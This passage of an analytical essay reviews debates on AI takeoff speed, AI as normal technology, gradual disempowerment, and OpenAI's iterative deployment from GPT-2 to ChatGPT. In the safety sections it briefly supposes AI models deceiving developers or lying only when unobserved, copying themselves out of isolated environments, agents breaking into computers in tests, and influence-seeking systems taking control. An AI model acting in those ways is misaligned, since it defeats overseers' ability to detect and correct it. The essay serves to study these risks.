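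That concession matters because a fast takeoff by his definition no longer looks unprecedented. It is less clear how much weight to give it, since the ancient figures are sparse and mostly come from one economist, J. Bradford DeLong, and both exceptions belong to the same transition.

### Which measures matter

Yudkowsky doesn't think that counting jumps in many different technologies reveals much about AI. As with human evolution, he complains that Christiano assumes smoothness and then explains away the exceptions. The approach leads readers to think of competitive manufacturing, where many firms' small improvements make products slightly better every year. If an AI's power to change the world behaves more like a nuclear chain reaction, a smooth history of bridge spans and book prices is irrelevant.

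Astral Codex Ten calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was gradual, and the other compares it to the atomic bomb, which was sudden. With enough ingenuity, one could defend even a far-fetched comparison. In the blog's view, both men were trying to avoid this kind of argument, and neither entirely succeeded.

Christiano answers that the relevant measures are the ones people are working hard to improve. As he argued about chimpanzees, abrupt changes are more likely in qualities nobody has been trying to improve.

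The Paris Gun fits this explanation. Germany used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, and its shells rose about 25 miles. The previous record that AI Impacts knows of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Its purpose was to frighten the Parisians. Engineers may have had the ability to build something like it for years but no good reason to.

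Grace's figures also make Christiano's explanation more plausible, though they don't confirm it. She separated out "product features", which are desirable qualities of a product but not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Including jumps that weren't robust, the 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. However, she lists it as an open question whether trends become smoother when people put more effort into improving them, which is the claim Christiano's explanation most depends on.

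Christiano also argues that a belief in fast takeoff implies checkable predictions about the near future. Anyone who expects a sudden jump to AGI is predicting that earlier AI won't transform the world first. He pressed Yudkowsky to bet on nearer developments, and they eventually agreed on a bet about the mathematics Olympiad. Such bets are a better way to make progress than trading historical examples, but they can't settle everything, because AI could improve smoothly for years and still reach a threshold later.

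### How Christiano's odds have moved

When Christiano wrote his essay, he gave about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff by his economic test. He separately gave about a 10 to 20% chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

He later raised the 30% to between 40 and 50%, but moved almost all of that probability to scenarios close to the boundary, such as one where output grows enormously over four years without quite doubling. His probability for much more abrupt scenarios fell below 10%, though he says the figure depends on how one defines them. He therefore became more confident that there would be no sudden leap, even though he was less sure that AI would pass his economic test.

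He reasoned partly that the economic output of general AI systems already seemed to be growing more than threefold a year, which is roughly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff if human and AI output simply add up. He also thinks AI and people working together will slow takeoff. Current systems are better at short tasks than long ones, so people can do the longer-term planning, and he gives perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

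He also thinks much will depend on how large the AI industry becomes before AI transforms the world. If its revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considers a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counts as slow depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AGI. It may also depend on whether one values AI research by what it would have cost to hire people to do it. Two people could therefore watch the same takeoff near the boundary and disagree about whether it was fast because they valued these things differently. For this reason, his higher number doesn't show that he has moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

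### Continuity without a calendar

Google DeepMind has built its safety planning around a version of continuity that is not defined by economic output. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They make no such assumption about how fast AI will improve from one year to the next.

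Suppose AI improves by one step whenever the total inputs grow tenfold. If people take four years to increase the inputs that much, each step takes four years. If AI systems later take over the research and the inputs grow tenfold in a month, the next step takes a month. Capability plotted against time would then rise almost vertically, even though the relationship between capability and inputs had not changed.

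Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that automating AI research would cause a large jump with respect to time, and say that their assumption would still hold. Someone could therefore accept DeepMind's assumption and also expect the world to change beyond recognition within months. Davidson's three-year forecast is one example of a rapid takeoff that is still smooth in this sense.

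They explain in more detail than Christiano does why they expect smooth progress. Billions of dollars and thousands of researchers go into improving AI each year, and the work divides into many smaller problems. Some of these problems are bottlenecks. If a model's memory suddenly becomes excellent but its planning stays poor, the planning still limits what it can do. In other cases, one improvement can substitute for another, and overall progress is the sum of many advances, so a leap in one has only a small effect on the total. They also cite AI Impacts' historical work and evidence that broad benchmark scores have risen more smoothly than scores on individual tasks.

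They assume that developers will keep using roughly the current approach to building AI, and say they would have to rethink their whole plan if a radically different one replaced it. Yudkowsky expects something close to that, so on this point they have mostly set his view aside rather than answered it.

They find thresholds within the current approach the most convincing reason to expect a jump. Many new abilities might become available at once when a model can reason coherently enough. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare. Their example is having a model work through a problem step by step. This beats asking for the answer directly only once the model is large enough, but its results improve smoothly with size. The example is reasonable evidence about thresholds that developers have already passed, but weaker evidence about one that nobody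 has reached.

DeepMind's plan can tolerate sudden improvements that don't take a model from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably, since the worst harms require a model to carry out complicated plans reliably. Sudden improvements also need to be rare enough for a company to handle, and narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses limit the damage. These conditions are more useful than a general claim that progress is continuous, because a developer can check whether its latest model has violated one of them.

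### What it means for safety work

If progress is continuous, dangerous behaviour should appear in mild form first. An AI that tries to deceive its developers and gets caught should come before one that can deceive them for months. Developers could study that failure and test ways to prevent it on a system too weak to do lasting damage. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a sudden takeoff, in which the necessary theory of alignment would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. People who expect a slower takeoff have more reason to work on steering governments and companies, and less need to get every technical detail right in advance.

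Continuity also narrows what developers have to prepare for. Shah and colleagues argue that safety measures don't need to work against arbitrarily powerful AI as long as people can roughly predict what the next systems will be able to do. For example, a company could strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs its models before any model can copy itself out of them. The company would still have to anticipate that ability, but it could do so by extending current trends.

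If AI speeds up AI research, developers may have very little time between noticing a mild problem and facing a serious one. DeepMind says AI will have to speed up safety research as well. A leap in capability would then look less sudden relative to the amount of work AI systems had done to prepare for it. This seems plausible for work such as finding flaws in code or analysing a model's behaviour, but it depends on companies devoting enough of their AI labour to safety. Governments and courts might not be able to speed up in the same way.

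Some surprises could also come from outside the developer. Shah and colleagues note that someone might discover a new way of prompting or organising existing models that makes them much more capable. Users would then suddenly gain abilities that the company had never tested for safety, even though the underlying model hadn't changed.

A gradual takeoff has disadvantages too. Several groups would probably have powerful AI at the same time, and some of their systems might be misaligned. The aligned systems would have to compete with those while remaining safe. Christiano agrees that neither kind of takeoff is easier in every respect, and that some safety plans work only in one or the other.

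Developers also have to diagnose mild problems correctly. Suppose a company catches its model lying and trains it until the lies stop. The training may have made the model honest, or taught it to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. The two outcomes would look the same on the company's existing tests.

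## The case that impacts will be slow even if capabilities are not

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly powerful AI will appear, but both expect it to transform the world soon afterward. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity. Their 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if the technology keeps improving rapidly.

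They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. But they deny that a sudden leap in what AI can do would change the rest of the economy just as suddenly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore make their view more or less convincing. The relevant evidence is how people and firms use AI, and test scores provide little of it.

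### Four stages

In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn what works and what is safe |
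| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage may contribute little to success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam without being very useful to a law firm, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions.

The slowest stage largely determines when the effects arrive. Suppose a better model takes one year to develop, a reliable product takes another year, and an industry needs twenty years to reorganise around it. Developing the model twice as fast would shorten the twenty-two-year total by only six months.

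Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. In the steam age, a factory ran on one large central power plant. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, recounts from a conversation with Narayanan that early attempts at electrification brought little advantage, and that the large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor. Steam was also slow to have an effect. The IMF (2025), citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, reports that it raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small fraction of the economy.

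Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and making much use of it. At the time of Narayanan's talk, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

The barrier in that last example fell quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the type of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably count this as evidence that products matter as much as models. But it also shows that a company that controls a product used by hundreds of millions of people can remove some barriers very quickly. It has much less control over the barriers in the last stage. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic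 control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the delay has clearly been costly.

### Adoption by firms

The best evidence on how fast American firms are adopting AI comes from a nationally representative government survey run every two weeks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks.

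Older figures from the same survey are much lower, but the question was narrower. Until November 2025, firms reported only whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did was about 10% in late 2025, double the rate in mid-2024, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. The Census Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share was about 18%. The jump between the two series is probably due more to the new wording than to a change in how many firms use AI.

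On the new question alone, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). This roughly matched firms' plans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a special supplement to the survey, found that firms expected to reach 22% within six months. Plans had also matched use a year earlier. About 9% of firms planned to be using AI by the middle of 2025, and about that many were (Federal Reserve, 2026).

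Growth has been steady, but eight months of data are too few to show whether the share of firms using AI is rising by a fixed amount or at a fixed percentage rate. Half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a point a month, or in less than three if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by number of employees, the 18% rises to 32%. Even without that weighting, 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already use AI. However, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Large firms have adopted AI widely, but most adopters have yet to reorganise much of their work around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

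### Writing code and shipping it

AI has advanced furthest in software, so software should be among the first fields to show large effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same calendar week a year earlier, so that few of the comparison group would already be using AI privately.

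The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Developers who used all three recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions for other people to use.

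Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other changes and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose that some stage of the work depends equally on the amount of code, *C*, and the amount of human effort, *H*, and both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

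(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to deal with all of it.

The bottleneck eases if AI starts doing the reviewing too. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations together, and the estimates suggest that agents already help with stages after the writing. The study therefore shows that large gains on one task can shrink on the way to a finished product, but it gives no reason to think that people will keep doing the stages they do now.

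Demand may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found that most had more new apps since mid-2025, but that people's use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased. Either the extra apps are poor or users take time to find them, and the data are consistent with both.

The study could overstate a tool's effect if developers adopt it just as they begin a busy period. Matching on earlier activity and running the same test on non-AI tools reduce this problem but do not remove it. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

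Business surveys are consistent with these results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings was unchanged at 37%. The measure is rough because it counts effects of any size, and firms may struggle to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but it is less informative about the future because AI might be slow to change the economy for two reasons. Institutions may adapt slowly whatever AI can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or AI may still be too unreliable to replace people at the stages where work piles up. If unreliability is the main obstacle, better models could remove it quickly.

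### Effects that don't need diffusion

Some of AI's most important effects might not depend on ordinary firms. A developer can use its own AI to do AI research without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. An agent that can act online can break into other organisations' computers, as some did during tests in 2026, and its targets don't need to have adopted AI. Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by GDP also applies here, since a single very capable system could be dangerous long before the average firm learns to use one.

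Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. A laboratory that uses its own model has, in one sense, deployed it. But few of the outside checks their argument relies on, such as professional liability and cautious customers, apply inside the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't improve without limit in isolation. Narayanan thinks models have learned most of what internet text can teach them and now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main difference between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Superintelligence in that scenario develops largely inside one laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect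 each advance to depend on feedback from people using the last one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for medicine than for programming or mathematics. A company needs hospitals to find out how its AI performs with patients, but it can check on its own computers whether a program runs or a proof is valid. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happens.

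The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a reasonable objection to relying on electricity as a precedent, because people had to redesign factories around electric motors themselves, whereas an AI might help a firm reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about safety relies less on their argument about diffusion than one might expect. They say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. On safety, they mainly argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this isn't particularly hard. So someone could expect the economy to take decades to change and still worry about what a laboratory's most capable model might do next year.

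### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, when AI automates one part of a job or a research project, some other part will hold up the rest.

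They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they don't expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI requires long experience of the real world. *AI 2027* holds that it probably will happen. At the time of the essay, the median dates of three of its contributors were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

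The next few years may do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Excellent test scores and modest economic effects would be consistent with both views.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* on policy more than one might expect. According to the essay in *Asterisk* magazine, both sides think that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also think that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will produce an explosion of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for these positions suggests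 that they don't rely entirely on slow diffusion to keep people safe.

### Gradual decline

Even if AI changes the world slowly, the outcome could be very bad. Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will be good at achieving measurable goals, which are often poor substitutes for what people want. Police forces could reduce reported crimes by discouraging complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers. At first people would notice such problems and correct them. As AI took over more of the work, they would find it harder to tell whether things were really improving, and eventually they could lose the ability to change course. Christiano also thought this could end in a sudden loss of control if AI systems that seek influence had spread widely by then.

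*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event on a huge scale, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. For example, disinformation might erode trust in government while automation displaces workers and cyberattacks make vital services less reliable. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then cause several weakened systems to fail together.

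Kasirzadeh argues that harms researchers usually treat as ordinary social problems may add up to an existential risk. Her argument depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves the question of where they lie to other work, so it is hard to know when the harms have reached that point. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to study how the harms interact than for estimating how likely a collapse is.

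*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a collapse or an AI rebellion. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today not only because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces human work, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

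Each step in this direction may look sensible to whoever takes it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers and investments because the AI decides better and faster. Rivals that keep a person in charge of every decision lose business, so they start letting AI decide too. Workers see less point in training for jobs that AI may soon do, and firms see less point in training them, which gives firms even more reason to use AI.

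The government might then tax AI companies and support people who have lost their wages. Most people could be richer. But the government would no longer depend on their work for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil income and have less need to answer to their citizens. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, the government would not have to worry about officers refusing its orders. Citizens could still vote, but they would have lost much of what has made governments listen to them.

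Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. Paying people an income from AI profits protects them from the market but makes them dependent on the state. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence the rules and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

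This kind of failure would be hard to detect through iterative deployment. A developer that tested each new model for disobedience or deception might find none, since every AI in this scenario could be doing what its user asks. The harm comes from the combined decisions of millions of users, and it would show up in figures such as labour's share of income or the proportion of corporate decisions made by AI.

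Slow diffusion would delay the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it wouldn't change the outcome. In their account, people lose influence through the spread of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage. The two views differ most over whether institutions will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and they think much of people's future work will consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. If they are right, people will keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become a better choice than people for almost all work, and competition to make careful human oversight too expensive.

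The main objection to these accounts is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers, voters and governments would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it, perhaps well before AI was powerful enough to replace them, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the technology ever arrives.

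His complaint is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and argue that lobbying, surveillance and competition between states would weaken it. But their argument works best if resistance comes late. People would have much more leverage if they organised while the economy still needed their labour and the army still needed soldiers. A slow, unopposed slide therefore seems less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. That is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička expects the alternative to include serious social conflict, reversals and sudden shifts. The political reaction might be uneven even if AI's capabilities and adoption both grew smoothly.

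## The case for learning by deployment

Even if dangerous behaviour appears in a mild form first, developers have to notice it. Supporters of iterative deployment think laboratory tests alone will miss too much, because nobody can predict everything people will do with a new system.

OpenAI is the company most closely associated with this policy. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), Mądry told a US Senate forum that much of the company's understanding of AI safety came from iterative deployment.

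### How the loop works

A developer first tests a new system itself and invites outside experts to look for flaws. If the results are acceptable, it gives a small group access and monitors how they use the system. When it finds a failure that its tests missed, it fixes the failure and adds a test for it. Then it gives more people access. The developer also uses what it learned to design the next system, which goes through the same steps.

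OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from deploying GPT-3, which it opened to selected developers in 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It caught hundreds of users trying to misuse the model, often in ways it hadn't expected or had thought would be less common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Existing academic tests were a poor guide to these problems, so OpenAI developed its own measures of toxic text and programs to detect content that broke its rules. It used both to improve its models' training data. It ended the waiting list for GPT-3 once it was more confident it could catch misuse.

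One of OpenAI's original safeguards, a limit on how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, turned out to address the wrong problem. The company had set the limit because past propagandists wrote long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts, and found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts that spread or promote misleading content might be the greater danger.

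This is OpenAI's account of its own success, and it doesn't show how much the company could have learned from more laboratory testing. But the length limit illustrates why testing may not be enough. People who had studied disinformation for years chose a safeguard that did little, and they learned this by trying the alternative with real customers.

Some failures are also too rare to show up in a laboratory. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this, whereas a million real conversations would include about ten cases. The developer would still have to find those ten, so it may learn very little from wide use without good monitoring.

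The developer also needs to be able to take the system back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can suspend a user or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running their own copies. A developer can also lose this control by accident. Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

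Another weakness is that the developer usually chooses the early users, who may hesitate to report embarrassing results if they think doing so will end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, which would also make it more likely that testers try a wide range of uses.

### The Collingridge dilemma

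Iterative deployment is a response to the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have kept cars out of its centre in 1900, when hardly anyone owned one, but it had little reason to.

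Releasing a system to a few people first lets developers learn about its effects while it is still easy to change. OpenAI (2020) gave essentially this reason for how it released GPT-3. The company said it couldn't anticipate all the consequences, so it began with a private trial and reviewed each customer's application before it went live. It also kept the model on its own computers so that it could change people's access if harmful uses emerged.

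Iterative deployment helps with the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Each wider release gives more people and businesses a reason to want the system to stay available. A company can quickly withdraw a model from a thousand testers, but withdrawing it from millions of paying customers would be much harder. Iterative deployment therefore works best when the developer learns most of what it needs from the early, small releases.

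### Three purposes

In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says iterative deployment helps it understand safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from AI. These three purposes require different kinds of release.

A developer may need only a small, closely monitored group of users to find common failures, as in OpenAI's trial of longer texts. It needs many more users to find rare failures or to learn what determined criminals will try.

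Society can adapt to AI only if people outside the companies building it know what it can do. OpenAI has given society's need to adapt as a reason both for holding systems back and for releasing them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes OpenAI's decision in 2019 to publish only a small version of GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time, partly so that society could get used to large language models. By 2023 OpenAI was arguing that releasing systems early would give people more time to adjust. The two ideas are compatible, since holding back a powerful system delays the danger and releasing a weaker one lets people start preparing. But people gain little time if the next system arrives before they have adjusted to the current one. Some preparation doesn't require a public release. In 2024 OpenAI suggested that operators of critical infrastructure could get early access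 to a model to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

The benefits to users are a reason for wide release even if the developer learns nothing from it. These benefits also bring in money. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning from products in use suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and argues that the company releases models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case just happens to support this for now. OpenAI has been fairly open about the money. In 2020, the first reason it gave for selling access to GPT-3 rather than publishing the model was that sales would help pay for its research. A commercial motive is a reason to ask whether a particular release is larger than the developer needs for learning, though it doesn't make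 the safety argument wrong.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not publish the full model, because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of the size. In May it released one about a quarter of the size and began to share the larger versions privately with research partners. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November.

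OpenAI reported in August that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. At least five other groups had built their own copies of GPT-2, so OpenAI could delay wide access to such models but not prevent it.

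Detecting machine-written text had proved difficult. OpenAI's research suggested that detectors' accuracy was in the low to mid 90s per cent, while a practical system would need at least 99.9%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 genuine ones, so more than four out of five flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

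OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence of safety, because the company couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies. It acknowledged in May that its decisions relied partly on expert guesses about uses it couldn't observe. Most of what it reported in August came from research rather than watching the public use GPT-2. The episode is therefore clearer evidence for the value of taking time to study a model before releasing it than for the value of the release itself.

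With GPT-3, OpenAI could watch how people used the model, and it took the same approach with ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment and asked users to report problems it didn't know about. It offered prizes for some of the best reports. It also said lessons from GPT-3 and other earlier models had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards.

ChatGPT was only a small advance in capability, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models in early 2022 and developers were already using a closely related one. But it greatly widened access, because anyone could now try such a model for free in a web browser. OpenAI took longer over its next major model, GPT-4, spending more than six months on safety work before releasing it to the public. Even so, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published by OpenAI, argued that there is a limit to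 what developers can learn in a laboratory, and that the company couldn't predict all the ways people would use or abuse its systems.

### OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so the company thought it would do better to learn quickly from experience than to plan everything in advance. It hoped that releasing less powerful systems first would keep the world from having only "one shot to get it right" and let people work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were relatively low.

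According to this argument, one reason to release systems early is to make the transition gradual for the public. Progress therefore doesn't need to be especially smooth, as long as developers have some weaker systems to release along the way.

OpenAI also expected the last stages of the transition to be fast even if the early ones were slow, because AI might speed up its own development. It thought the companies building AGI might then have to slow down together at critical points. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but didn't say how it would recognise such a shift. This could happen, for example, if releases were helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race.

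The 2025 statement relies more on AI progress being continuous. OpenAI argues that if AGI came as a single jump, developers could only practise for it by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". But if the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

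Continuity alone doesn't support this conclusion, because a developer can also learn from its current system by testing it in a secure environment or giving it to a few trusted users. The argument also needs a reason to think that developers learn more from a wider release. GPT-3 provides one for misuse, which depends on what outsiders decide to do. The reason is weaker for misalignment, because it may show up when a company's own staff use the model. When OpenAI defended iterative deployment again in 2026, its example was a model that it had tried out, paused, retested and restored, all within the company.

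The argument also depends on AI's failures changing as smoothly as its usefulness. Mowshowitz objects that AI could become steadily more useful until, at some point, existing precautions stop working. He thinks this is likely to happen just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability could cause both. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often with only minor changes, and he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be similar enough.

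OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. In its 2025 statement, the company warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned AI by default, because lessons from earlier models or different methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems". It also describes models that reason step by step before answering as a new paradigm, so some lessons from older chatbots might already not apply. OpenAI planned to learn about these new models by releasing them too. This is consistent with its policy, but it means a major change in how developers train AI may force them to relearn much of what they knew.

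OpenAI calls the principle behind this approach "embracing uncertainty", by which it means treating safety as a science and learning from deployment as well as theory. Trager thought the company was moving away from mathematical proofs of safety and found it strange to rely less on a useful tool. But OpenAI hadn't rejected theory and said only that it couldn't foresee every problem from theory alone.

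Mowshowitz's criticism is harder to answer. He argues that if a company is very unsure whether a system is safe to release, it would be strange to respond by releasing it anyway, especially if nobody can undo the release. He thinks the company should ask whether a release would remove more uncertainty than it creates. He supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. OpenAI does say that if a model becomes too dangerous for public release, it may restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model has developed.

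### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, helped decide how to release GPT-2 and was the first author of the company's 2022 account of what it had learned from GPT-3. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of OpenAI's 2025 statement but objected strongly to what it said about GPT-2. OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to the old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage replied that this belief had nothing to do with it, and that the release was already iterative deployment, since the company published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

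The documents mostly support him. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was holding GPT-2 back because of the risk of misuse and made no argument about how AGI would arrive. In 2024 OpenAI told the US government about GPT-2's staged release, then said that both its products and the models it had published had shown the benefits of iterative deployment.

However, Brundage's account slightly oversimplifies how the staged release began. In February OpenAI called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, without committing to publish the larger versions. It adopted staged release in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. GPT-2 also wasn't fully a case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI was releasing one model in several sizes. But the company did use each stage to decide what to do next, which is what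 matters for Brundage's argument.

Brundage was more worried about what the new history implied for future decisions. He thought it put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to be careful, so OpenAI would keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model all at once has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Nine times out of ten, a company that holds back such a model will later find that nothing bad would have happened. If it counts each of those cases as a mistake, it will become less careful, even though its caution may have been right every time. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight.

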